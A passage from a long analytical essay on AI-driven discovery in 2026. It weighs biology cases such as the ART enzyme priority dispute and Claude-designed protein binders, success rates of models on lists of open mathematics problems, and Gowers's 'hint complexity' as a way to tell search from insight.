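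Outside scientists disagreed about what this shows. Recul quotes Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, who said such systems are "really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts" and pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London saw a real shift, because an agent took a broad direction and used its own judgement about what mattered. Both descriptions fit the facts. People chose the type of enzyme, but nobody asked for repeats, and no checker could have confirmed that the agent's finding was interesting. In the mathematical cases, people had stated the question exactly. ART is therefore better evidence for a new kind of intelligence than its modest content would suggest, though it is still one lead from 949 sessions.

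### The Copenhagen claim

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. Bot Mutiny, drawing on a New York Times story, reports that he first came across them in 2022 and that the team called them "jumbotrons", after the jumbo phages that carry them. The team had known about the repeats for more than a year but had published nothing. They had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it.

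Mestre suggested that this information might have helped train later versions of the model. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, that its molecular biologists cannot see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. According to Recul, Mestre does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and accepts that he can't show it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on much more existing knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" implies.

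Reverse transcriptases were a promising test case, with existing research to draw on. Earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase in ART, though apparently not the array or the partner gene. *UG/Abi*, by Mestre, Gao and colleagues, had surveyed a diverse family of bacterial reverse transcriptases involved in defence. One of its co-authors was Feng Zhang, the CRISPR pioneer whom Anthropic later quoted calling the ART work "genuinely intriguing". *Antiviral reverse transcriptases reveal the evolutionary origin of telomerase* describes another bacterial enzyme, which makes repeated DNA. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that many researchers knew about systems like ART.

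So ART may have been new to the published literature but not to biologists. Whether it was new to Claude matters more for choosing between the two readings. If the model never had access to Mestre's work, the fact that he came first doesn't diminish what the agent did. It even supports the value of the finding, because experts had independently judged the same pattern worth years of study. If his drafts were in the training data, the agent may have been partly remembering them. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* reports that Mestre also sees this as the real issue.

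The signals inside the model cannot show whether it remembered the drafts, because a model that did would also respond to the repeats. Repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's team first shared its findings with Claude would be a better test. Success would rule out those shared findings as the source, but failure would be ambiguous because the older model would also be weaker.

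### Designing proteins to order

The protein experiment from August has clearer numbers. A binder is a small protein that latches onto a target protein, as many drugs do. According to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), the company's staff chose 16 targets and wrote a prompt of roughly 30,000 tokens. Claude chose where on each target the binders should attach, ran publicly available specialist design programs, and selected 30 designs per target in each run. The staff approved access requests and kept the machines running but gave no scientific guidance. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins.

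One target gave inconclusive measurements. Against the other 15, Claude produced 354 binders from 1,320 designs, with at least one binder for 14 of the targets. Fourteen out of 15 sounds impressive, but it is the weaker of the two figures. If each design has a probability p of binding, the probability that at least one of n designs binds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

According to Anthropic, 10% to 15% of designs bind in a typical campaign. With p at 0.1 and n at 30, the formula gives 96%, so an ordinary campaign would also succeed against nearly every target if all were equally hard. Some are harder than others, so 14 is a somewhat better result than this calculation suggests. The share of designs that bound is better evidence. It ranged from 22.6% to 35.1% depending on the model and set-up, about twice the usual rate.

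Against one protein, RBX1, Claude's rate was 40%, compared with 3.7% for entrants in an earlier public competition. Its top-ranked design also bound more tightly than the winning entry. Adaptyv Bio, which ran the competition, described Claude's skill as expert-level. But the entrants may not have had Claude's resources, which included up to 2,500 hours on advanced chips for that target. To separate the model's contribution from that of the design programs and computing, someone would have to give the same programs and computing time to a human expert and to a simple script that runs the programs in a fixed order.

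Memory is a less likely explanation. Anthropic included two targets from recent competitions so that Claude couldn't rely on recorded successes, and Claude found binders for both. The failures were odd, though. None of 90 designs convincingly bound to a bacterial protein called MBP. On TNFα, a difficult target for arthritis drugs, Opus 4.8 succeeded where the generally stronger Mythos Preview failed, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

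### Other systems, from leukaemia to yeast

Google's Co-Scientist, described in *Nature* in May 2026, is a group of agents that run on the company's Gemini models. After a researcher types in a goal, some agents propose hypotheses and others criticise them. The system then ranks the hypotheses in a tournament of paired comparisons. It suggested existing drugs as new treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia. Specialists chose which to test, and several reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in the laboratory.

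Gary Peltz's group at Stanford tested the system's suggestions for treating liver fibrosis, or scarring, on small pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells. Drugs aimed at two of its three suggested targets reduced the scarring, whereas two drugs that Peltz had picked did not. Direct comparisons with an expert are rare in this literature, but this one covered only five drugs. If the two successes had been distributed among the five at random, there would have been a 30% chance that both were the system's choices.

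Co-Scientist's third test resembles the Copenhagen dispute, except that the researchers set it up on purpose. A team at Imperial College London had worked out, but not yet published, how certain pieces of DNA spread among many species of bacteria. These pieces travel in virus-like particles and pick up tails from different phages, and the tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter. When the team described the puzzle to Co-Scientist, the system ranked the team's explanation first. However, the material it received included the team's 2023 paper, which had already shown that these pieces take phage tails, so reaching the full explanation required a real but short further step.

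Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse, also appeared in *Nature* that month. Its developers chose the disease, dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and proposed helping certain cells in the retina to clear away debris. It suggested drugs, people tested them on cells, and Robin analysed the data and planned the next round. This led to ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug. As with the unit distance proof, the result combined known ingredients in a new way, but the evidence that the drug works for this disease comes from cells in a dish.

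OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks gave GPT-5 the numerical goal of lowering the cost of making a protein in a mixture without living cells. The model designed the mixtures and an automated laboratory tested them. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* stresses the speed of the process. After 36,000 reactions, the cost was about 40% below the best published figure. A conventional optimisation program might also have done well with so many trials, so comparing GPT-5 with one would be more informative than comparing it with the published figure.

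Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden combined language-model agents with a logic-based learning program and robots that grow yeast. The system proposed how pairs of substances would affect the yeast's growth and then tested these hypotheses. It found, for example, that glutamate makes yeast more sensitive to the compound spermine. The finding is minor, but machines did more of the work here than in the medical studies.

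| Case | Who set the goal | Who did the experiments | Comparison | What the experiments confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Anthropic's scientists, loosely | Anthropic's scientists | Known enzyme families | The array produces short RNAs |
| Protein binders | Anthropic's staff | Two outside companies | Typical hit rates and competition entries | Binding to 14 of 15 targets |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia | Google's researchers and specialists | Human scientists | Untreated cells | Fewer leukaemia cells survive |
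| Co-Scientist, liver | Stanford researchers | Stanford researchers | Untreated tissue and an expert's choices | Less scarring in grown tissue |
| Co-Scientist, phage tails | Imperial researchers | Imperial researchers, beforehand | Their unpublished answer | The system's top explanation matches |
| Robin | FutureHouse's researchers | Human scientists | Untreated cells | Retinal cells clear more debris |
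| GPT-5 with Ginkgo | OpenAI and Ginkgo | Automated laboratory with human support | Best published cost | About 40% lower cost |
| Chalmers | University researchers | Mostly robots | Yeast given each substance alone | Effects of some pairs on growth |

People set every goal, as they did in mathematics. But the confirmed results in biology settle less than a proven theorem does. A protein that binds its target is an early step towards a drug, and a drug that works on cells often fails in patients.

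### Why slow checking changes the evidence

Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a program can check a candidate in mathematics at negligible cost, while each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative. This limits what a system can discover in biomedicine by trial and error. Suppose one attempt in a million succeeds. With a million attempts and a proof checker, a system has a 63% chance of at least one success. With 500 laboratory tests, its chance is about one in 2,000.

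*A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering*, by Singh, Lane and colleagues, describes a system that needs only a protein's sequence and a measurable goal. According to CABBI (2025), a US bioenergy research centre, the system improved two enzymes in four weeks, testing fewer than 500 variants of each, and made one of them 26 times as active. A protein of 250 amino acids has more than 11 million variants that differ from it in just two places, so a system that succeeds after so few tests must be choosing its candidates well.

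Noise makes mass testing even worse. Suppose a system proposes 10,000 hypotheses, 100 of them true, and the test passes 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. It will pass 80 true hypotheses and 495 false ones, so only about one in seven positive results is right. More guesses of the same quality would add false leads in the same proportion. Mathematicians hardly face this problem, because a proof checker almost never passes an invalid proof.

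A success in biology is therefore better evidence of good judgement per attempt than a success in mathematics, but only when the selection happens in the laboratory. In the binder experiment, Claude used specialist programs to discard weak designs before anyone made a protein, so a great deal of trial and error took place on computers. Good tools can make an even bigger difference in routine tasks. Luebbert, writing on Anthropic's website, describes a test in which several companies' agents had to retrieve virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough to build reliable datasets, but accuracy rose to nearly 100% once her team gave the agents a program made for the job.

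Biology has also produced nothing yet to match the Riemann proof. The tool reading predicts this, because reinforcement learning gets much less feedback where checking is slow. Anthropic says that most of the recent AI discoveries are in areas where checking is relatively fast. But slow checking also delays the confirmation of discoveries. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that physical tests of new proteins still take weeks, whatever the software, and trials in patients take years. Even a model that was as good at biology as at mathematics would have far fewer confirmed discoveries in biology by now, so the gap between the two fields is only weak evidence for the tool reading.

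## Success rates on lists of unsolved problems

Mathematics is the best field for asking how often AI succeeds, as well as what it has achieved, because mathematicians can check results quickly. Calculating a success rate requires the number of problems a system tried, which companies seldom publish. Terence Tao complained in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that "successes are announced and failures are not" (quoted in Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

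OpenAI's October release made for one of the biggest days in the history of mathematics, but it didn't state how many problems the model had tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems and got 372 results. OpenAI counts 63% of those results as full solutions, which is about 234, or 6% of the problems tried.

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) covers all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026. The papers in which AI had made a substantive contribution contained 717 records of named open problems, of which 510 (71%) were labelled resolved, 93 partly resolved, 103 open and 11 unclear. The 71% is not a success rate, because mathematicians rarely write a paper about a problem on which an AI made no progress. An AI assigned the labels from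 the papers' text, and nobody checked the mathematics. The oldest "resolved" entry is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948, and versions of the sum-product conjecture appear twice.

The survey is more useful for showing where AI is used. Combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, accounts for 10% of the papers but 23% of those with substantive AI use. In the study of partial differential equations, a field of nearly the same size, only about 2% of papers report such use. Jin and colleagues can't tell whether the difference reflects what the models are good at or who is trying them. Either way, a success rate pooled across published papers mostly reflects results in a few fields.

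### Neglected conjectures at $50 each

The remedy is to settle the list of problems before anyone runs a model. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) did this with 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, whose contributors often add guesses about the sequences they submit. Tsoukalas and colleagues had already assembled the list. They started with 2,649 open conjectures, used Google's Gemini to pick 500 that were interesting, not famous and suitable for automated proof, and translated those into Lean. One of the easier conjectures is that 43 is the largest number that has at most two different digits in every base from 3 up to one less than itself.

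Each model got one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture, with a budget of $50, Lean, some standard mathematical software and no internet access. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the 492 (30%), GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. On a random subset of 100 conjectures with $200 each, Claude Fable 5 reached 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol 43%. The solve rate rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. Giving the models 476,000 mathematics papers to consult made no difference.

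Months earlier, Tsoukalas and colleagues' more elaborate proof-finding system had settled 44 of the same 492 conjectures. The general-purpose models, with a few simple tools, settled more than three times as many.

Claude Opus 4.8's successful attempts cost about $10 each on average, but that figure leaves out the failures. If every failed attempt used its full $50 budget, the total comes to about $127 per solved conjecture. That is still very cheap for new mathematics, though there may not have been much demand for these results. Adamczewski thinks most of the conjectures had received little attention. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no outside references, and one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the conjectures.

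A few problems were also easier than their proposers intended. One conjecture says that a sequence matches another sequence from a published figure, apart from a shift. The Lean version defines the second sequence as a copy of the first, so the proof was immediate. Nobody has checked the whole list for such errors, which probably inflate the scores a little.

### Problems an expert chose because they were hard

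Bloom used to object when people treated his whole catalogue of Erdős's problems as a test of AI. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure, with solutions that were straightforward modifications of known techniques. The count also depends on what qualifies as a problem. Tsoukalas and colleagues' count of nine solved Erdős problems is out of 353 formal statements, some of which are parts or variants of a single problem. Adamczewski and Bloom count only four problems as unambiguously resolved.

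So Bloom picked the 68 conjectures that seemed hardest and most interesting from the problems still open in August 2026. A solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and again had to produce a Lean proof. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none.

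Two of those models had just solved more than 40% of the integer-sequence conjectures on a smaller budget. The drop can't be bad luck, because a model with a true success rate above about 4% would rarely fail 68 times in a row. Lean may explain part of it, since harder arguments tend to rely on theory that Mathlib lacks, and the model has to write that theory first. Claude's zeros also came about three months before the Riemann proof, so they no longer reflect what Anthropic's best models can do.

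Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, less systematically, which brought the number of solved conjectures to five and total spending to over $220,000. Astra solved one of the five in all six attempts, another in all four, and the other three in only some attempts. It made 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures without solving any, and most of the problems on the list seem to have been out of its reach at these budgets. Its chance of success therefore varied widely between problems, and the 3% score isn't its chance of solving any given one.

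The conjecture that Astra disproved in six out of six attempts concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A graph's chromatic number is the fewest colours needed so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a graph could need infinitely many colours even if every finite piece of it was very close to needing only two. Astra proved that if the pieces are close enough, three colours always suffice. Its cheapest successful attempt cost $47, and Adamczewski and Bloom describe the argument as elementary. An expert had included the problem in a list of the hardest he could find, perhaps because people had expected the opposite answer, as with the unit distance conjecture.

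Another of the five was probably the oldest open Erdős problem, from 1931. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 or 3, 5, 6, 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as you like. That solution cost $405, so it doesn't count towards the official score.

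### Problems with a checkable answer

Other lists use problems whose solution is an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a graph or a polynomial, so no formal proof is needed. HorizonMath is a list of 101 such problems. Some require an exact formula for a number that computers can only approximate, and a formula passes if enough of its digits match the approximation. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, HorizonMath's developers say such formulas are "best regarded as conjectures until proven".

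FrontierMath: Open Problems, from Adamczewski's research group Epoch AI, works in a similar way. Epoch writes a program to check solutions to each problem. Its older FrontierMath benchmark used problems with known answers, and Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) notes that OpenAI funded that benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Open problems have no known answers that could leak. But Epoch estimates that 10% to 40% of them have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect system would score well below 100%.

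Epoch grades the problems by how much a solution would matter. According to the blog post *Moderately Interesting*, an early version of the list had four problems graded "moderately interesting", five graded as solid results, three as major advances and three as breakthroughs. In March, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.4 Pro to solve one of the 15. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that the problem was in the lowest grade and that the mathematicians who posed it in 2019 had tried several times to solve it.

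| Grade | Problems | Solved by March 2026 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Solid result | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Major advance | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Breakthrough | 3 | 0 | 0% |

The numbers are far too small to show that success declines with importance, although the results look that way. If all 15 problems had been equally easy, the solved one would still have had a 27% chance of coming from the lowest grade. Three failures out of three are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%.

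In July, Epoch expanded the list to 50 problems and removed the one that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved, because it decided the problem wasn't notable enough. Taking that problem out of the March figures leaves no successes in 14. In August, Epoch marked a problem about a large symmetry group called M₂₃ as solved by humans, because its solvers couldn't separate their own ideas from the AI's. In September, it introduced a "human + AI" label and relabelled several problems. The count of AI successes could therefore rise or fall without any new mathematics.

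Epoch stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its website in June. Only OpenAI has bought access to the checking programs, so it can test its models privately, and outsiders may hear only about the successes. Left to Solve, a volunteer site that invites people to try their AI agents on open problems, keeps a "graveyard" of failed attempts.

### First Proof and its rule against human help

Running a model automatically keeps human ideas out of its solutions, but nobody knows how hard the problems on a list of open problems are. The First Proof project uses problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they have not yet published. Its organisers wrote in *First Proof* (2026) that they wanted to find out what AI can do "without an expert in the loop". Anyone could take part in the February batch, and nobody verified that entrants worked without expert help. For the June batch,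 described in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran the systems themselves. They gave each system ten problems and 24 hours to return its proofs, with no further human input. Thirty specialists then refereed the proofs without knowing which system had written them.

Before settling on the ten problems, the contributors tried their candidates on several leading models for up to 30 minutes, and no model solved any of the ten. The organisers dropped two other candidates because their answers followed quickly from published work. This selection makes the list harder for the AI systems, whereas the selection behind OEIS Open favoured them.

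At least one of the four systems earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this 70% is a combined result rather than any one system's score. If four systems each had an independent 26% chance of solving a problem, at least one of them would solve it about 70% of the time. These four weren't independent, since three of them relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. Running that model alone on all ten problems cost $117, while running a system from the University of California, Los Angeles, that called it repeatedly cost $4,799.

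The October batch allowed proofs of up to 12 pages instead of eight. ProofCouncil, an ETH Zürich-led system, passed nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra passed seven. The other three systems passed four, three and none. ProofCouncil alone passed more problems than all four systems together had in June. The problems and the scoring had both changed, so the increase doesn't measure how much the systems improved, but June's results are no longer a good guide to what AI can do.

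### Is it difficulty or neglect?

| List | Who had tried the problems | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| OEIS Open, $50 each | Mostly few people | 30% |
| OEIS Open, 100 problems at $200 each | Mostly few people | 44% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, $300 each | Many experts, often for decades | 3% |
| First Proof, June | The contributors, who succeeded | 70%, four systems combined |
| First Proof, October | The contributors, who succeeded | 90% |

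If AI mostly solves problems that people have neglected, its success rate reflects the amount of easy work mathematicians had left undone more than the models' ability, which fits easily with the view that AI is a better tool. Neglect couldn't explain success on problems that strong mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, so solving those as well would support the view that AI is a new kind of intelligence, at least within mathematics.

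Claude Fable 5's fall from 44% to zero fits either pattern, because Bloom's list is both harder and much better known. The two patterns would be difficult to tell apart using open problems alone. Neglected open problems range from easy to hard, but easy ones don't stay open once many people work on them, so nearly all the well-known problems that remain are hard for people.

The First Proof problems were new to everyone except their contributors, who recorded how long each had taken to solve. Larry Guth spent a third of his working time for about two weeks on his problem, and no system in June made substantial progress on it. Another problem took three specialists four to five weeks, yet one system solved it by a different route that impressed the referees. Richard Schwartz had spent about four years, on and off, on a conjecture closely related to his problem. Three systems solved the problem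 by adapting his published proof, and two of them didn't cite it. In these three cases, the time people needed was a poor guide to what AI could do. A similar published proof was a better guide, since Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems tended to do best on problems whose structure resembled results in the literature.

OpenAI's October results also fit badly with a simple decline. According to Leech and colleagues, the results include solutions to 90 of the 500 open problems in mathematics that AI models rank as most important. That is 18%, twice the model's overall rate of 9%. But the most important problems aren't necessarily the hardest, and it may be unwise to rely on AI models to decide which problems matter.

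A large share of the problems AI has solved were probably still open because few people had worked on them, but this isn't true of the famous ones. Bloom names three Erdős problems, including the unit distance conjecture, that had each been the subject of numerous papers before AI solved them. A score of 3% on his list is also not good evidence that AI is just a better tool. Nobody has given a mathematician 72 hours on each of the 68 problems, but experts have tried and failed to solve them for decades, so the human score would almost certainly be close to zero.

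## How much of a solution is search and how much is insight

Success rates don't show how AI solves open problems. The most serious technical argument for the view that AI is a better tool is that it may not need good ideas to solve them. If a checker never passes a wrong proof, a system can keep submitting attempts until one passes, and that proof is correct even if nothing in the system understood why it would work. With enough attempts, this method finds a proof of any statement that has one.

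Blind search can require an absurdly large number of attempts. A Lean proof of 1,000 characters, written with 64 different symbols, is one of 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. If 10,000 computers had each checked a billion texts a second since the Big Bang, they would have covered about 2¹⁰² of them. Many different texts may prove the same theorem, but nowhere near enough to make blind search practical.

The philosophers Dean and Naibo (2024) make a more general version of this point in *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*. According to a summary of the paper, finding a proof amounts to deciding whether a statement follows from some axioms. They use the difficulty of deciding this in general as a guide to how hard proofs are to find. For many mathematical theories that difficulty is very high, so they conclude that finding proofs will probably remain hard for machines too. The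 weak step is using the general case as a guide, since mathematicians ask about a tiny and unusual selection of statements, and people prove theorems despite the same limits. Still, their argument shows why a perfect checker isn't enough, because something has to choose what to check.

In practice, a language model chooses what to try. Anyone who considers AI a better tool therefore has to claim that fairly ordinary proposals are good enough if there are many of them. Some evidence supports this. *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* (2026) reports that a basic agent, which alternated between writing an attempt and checking it in Lean, solved the same Erdős problems as a more elaborate system, though it cost more on the hardest ones.

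### Measuring difficulty in hints

Timothy Gowers proposed a way to put numbers on this in his contribution to the *Remarks* by Alon and colleagues. The idea came out of discussions with Jacob Loader, Marco dos Santos and Anand Tadipatri. Gowers calls it "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts", after the shortest-program measure that Legg and Hutter also used. A simpler name is hint complexity. It works like this:

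1. Someone who knows a proof sends hints to an expert who doesn't, written as a string of 0s and 1s. The proof's difficulty is the length of the shortest string that lets the expert reconstruct it.
2. An expert can do without a hint of k bits by trying every string of that length, and there are 2ᵏ of those. The expert also needs some time t to turn the right hints into a proof. Gowers therefore suggests measuring difficulty by something like

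$$2^k + t$$

3. A short hint can be very surprising, and then it should count for more. The usual measure is surprisal: a hint that the expert thought had probability p of being right carries log₂(1/p) bits. One that seemed to have a one in 32 chance carries five bits.

Suppose that an expert needs 1,000 hours to find a proof alone, 100 hours with five bits of hints and ten hours with ten bits, and that each guess takes one hour. The formula then gives a total of 1 + 1,000 = 1,001 hours for guessing no bits, 32 + 100 = 132 hours for five and 1,024 + 10 = 1,034 hours for ten. Guessing five bits and working out the rest is the fastest of the three.

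The formula underestimates the time guessing takes. Gowers says that it leaves out the time spent exploring the possible hints, and that one can adjust for this. If every wrong hint took as long to explore as the right one, five bits of guessing would take 32 × 100 = 3,200 hours, and the expert would do better to work alone. The value of guessing therefore depends heavily on how quickly a mathematician or a machine can abandon a bad idea.

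### Hints for the unit distance disproof

To estimate the complexity of OpenAI's disproof from May, Gowers imagines a "hint book" in which commonly useful advice has a short code. He suggests three hints:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Take the best known construction and generalise it.
3. Try number fields of increasing degree, while keeping the size of the primes bounded.

The first hint, to look for a counterexample, would take one bit in the book, since the alternative is to look for a proof. But an expert who gave a counterexample a 5% chance would learn 4.3 bits from it. Gowers had thought a little about the problem himself, and it had never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. One reason was a related result. The unit distance conjecture says that among n points, no single distance can occur much more than n times. If that is true, the points must have nearly n different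 distances between them. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had already proved that they do, and Gowers expected the conjecture to follow.

Gowers thinks the second hint is easy to come up with, because mathematicians generalise constructions all the time. An expert who views Erdős's grid as a set of Gaussian integers would soon think of using other number fields.

Will Sawin supplied the third hint when Gowers asked him what an expert would need next. Sawin thought it would help a lot but probably wouldn't reduce the rest to an exercise. Gowers thinks the step is smaller than it looks, because the argument already uses number fields by then and replacing a fixed object with a changing sequence is fairly standard. But Jacob Tsimerman lists several choices that remain even after someone has decided to let the degree grow, such as how large to make the primes and how much they should split. He warns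 that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

Gowers doesn't give a total. For illustration, suppose an expert had a 1 in 20 chance of thinking of the first hint, 1 in 8 of the second and 1 in 1,000 of the third, and that four further choices had three plausible settings each. That makes about 13 million combinations, or 23.6 bits. Different guesses would easily change the total by ten bits in either direction.

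Gowers suspects that Guth and Katz's proof would have needed a much longer sequence of hints, because it used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. Guth and Katz turned a question about distances in the plane into one about lines in three-dimensional space, then used polynomials to control how often the lines meet. Gowers says he is "speculating wildly", and nobody has counted the bits for either proof. But if he is right, the comparison would justify his relief on learning that AI had found a disproof.

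The model's recorded reasoning suggests that it didn't find the third hint by chance. In a passage that Alon and colleagues quote, the model starts from the fact that the best arrangements can always have algebraic coordinates, though perhaps of enormous degree, and suggests that this degree may be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". That is a reason to let the degree grow, which the experts had missed or found too daunting to pursue.

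### What repeated attempts can buy

Suppose a proof needs k bits of guesses and each attempt makes all of them at random. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so a system needs about 2ᵏ attempts. In other words, N independent attempts are enough to guess about log₂ N bits. The figures below are illustrative, not measurements of any system.

| Independent attempts | Bits they buy |
|---|---|
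| 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 |
| 1 million | 19.9 |
| 130 billion | 36.9 |

OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, which would have contributed about 13 bits if they had worked independently. Using a hundred times as many would add fewer than seven bits and raise the computing cost from several million dollars to several hundred million.

Ordinary English carries about one bit per character, by a classic estimate, so 13 bits is roughly the information in the words "number fields". The comparison is crude, because an expert who already has the context needs fewer bits, but it shows that brute repetition can replace only a little advice.

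The last row is a deliberately generous upper limit on what repeated guessing could contribute. According to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, a consultancy's commentary, OpenAI's agents produced 130 billion output tokens (words or parts of words). Even if every token had been a separate guess at the whole solution, repetition would have supplied only 37 bits. If the proof needed 60 bits, the other 23 had to come from better guesses, each about eight million times more likely to be right than a random one.

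Repetition contributes about ten bits of information to a solution that a model finds once in 1,000 runs, and none to one it finds every time. GPT-6 Astra disproved one conjecture on Bloom's list of hard Erdős problems in all six of its attempts, so repeated runs don't explain that result.

However, a single run can contain a great deal of search. Arul Shankar saw the unit distance model try a vast number of ideas before it reached the crucial one. If it tried 1,000, search could have contributed about ten bits. A comment on the blog post *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* quotes OpenAI as saying that the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model rather than a system built to search through proof strategies. That rules out a special search program around the model, but the model could still have searched within its own reasoning.

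### Recognising a promising idea

The figures in the table are for a system that learns only at the end whether an attempt has worked. A system that can also judge partial ideas needs far fewer attempts. For example, a proof that requires ten choices in a row, with eight options each time, takes 30 bits to specify, so a system that can check only complete proofs would need about a billion attempts. A system that recognised the right option at each stage would need at most 80.

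Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but most valid steps lead nowhere, and Lean offers little help in choosing among them. Human mathematicians rely on experience to tell which steps are worth following, an ability Gowers (2026) calls a "nose" for progress in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* He wrote the post in August, days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. He suspected that models still had less of a nose than people and were better at trying many ideas, not necessarily novel ones, until one worked.

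His evidence came partly from the reactions of experts, who were often amazed at first and then decided that a suitable person could have found the solution with one small hint. He had also discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro. It often suggested approaches that looked worse the more he thought about them, or said it had reduced his question to a narrower one. These reductions sounded promising at first, but after five of them there was no obvious progress.

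Gowers also lists ways to find a mathematical example and asks which ones suit a model. Testing a stock of standard examples or picking one at random needs little judgement. Successive approximation needs more, because a mathematician makes a guess that will probably fail, works out what went wrong and designs the next guess to avoid it. He thinks people may keep an advantage where the possibilities multiply so quickly that even a computer has to discard most of them early. He suggests that current methods may be very inefficient, and that the models' speed and broad knowledge have hidden this so far.

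Gowers doubts that models will automatically develop a sense of which approaches are promising, because they learn from published proofs, which leave out the false starts, whereas people learn by doing. This contrast seems too strong, because reinforcement learning is also a form of learning by doing. But if training rewards only the final answer, a model may get the same reward even if it wastes 1,000 attempts on the way. Gowers proposes penalising models for exploring too many dead ends.

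### Problems with the measure

Hint complexity depends on which experts receive the hints. One of the ten August results concerns multicolour Ramsey numbers. If every two of n points are joined by a line in one of k colours, the Ramsey number is the smallest n that forces a triangle of a single colour. The model proved that this number grows faster than exponentially in k. Gowers thinks that many people had expected only exponential growth, but he had once worked on the problem in what turned out to be the right direction. The hint "Try to show that it grows faster" would therefore have been much more useful to them than to him.

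It may also be wrong to measure a model's achievement by the hints human experts would need. A geometer might never think to use class field theory, which a number theorist would use without a hint. A model has in some sense read both literatures, so it may need only a few bits of hints to find a proof for which any one person would need many. In that case its advantage is breadth of knowledge, which is neither brute search nor quite what people mean by insight.

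Some of what looks like a good guess by a model is the stored result of many attempts it made during training. Human intuition also comes from years of trying things, so anyone who counts all of the model's stored knowledge as search, to argue that the model is a better tool, would have to conclude that people have little insight too.

OpenAI's agents also weren't independent, because they exchanged messages. If one proved a useful lemma, the others could build on it, so the group could get much further than 13 bits. Copies of one model can also share a blind spot, and running 10,000 copies doesn't help if none of them would ever consider the right idea.

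Finally, nobody can be sure that a set of hints is the shortest that works, so its length is only an upper limit. It is also hard to find an expert who hasn't heard the main idea once a proof is public. A laboratory could avoid the second problem by using an older model, trained before the result came out, and giving it one hint at a time until it found the proof.

### What laboratories would have to publish

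| Figure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Number of runs on the problem, including failures | How many bits came from repetition |
| Length of each run and number of approaches tried | How much search took place within a run |
| Every prompt and later message from a person | Which hints people supplied |
| What the runs shared with each other | Whether to count them as independent |
| Papers in the training data or available during the run | Which hints were already in print |
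| Other problems tried | Whether the company selected a lucky success |

OpenAI has released some of these figures for Navier–Stokes, but a single large run doesn't show how often a new group of agents would succeed. The *Remarks* don't give the number of runs used to find the unit distance disproof.

Human hints are easy to overlook. Press accounts of the August result on the zeta function describe an employee leaving Claude to work, but the paper (Claude, 2026) states that Jarred Sumner posed the problem and "guided the investigation". The two accounts may be compatible, but even one message telling a model to drop an approach can save it several bits of search, so we need the exact messages to judge how much the human contributed.

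### Gowers's bet and the results since

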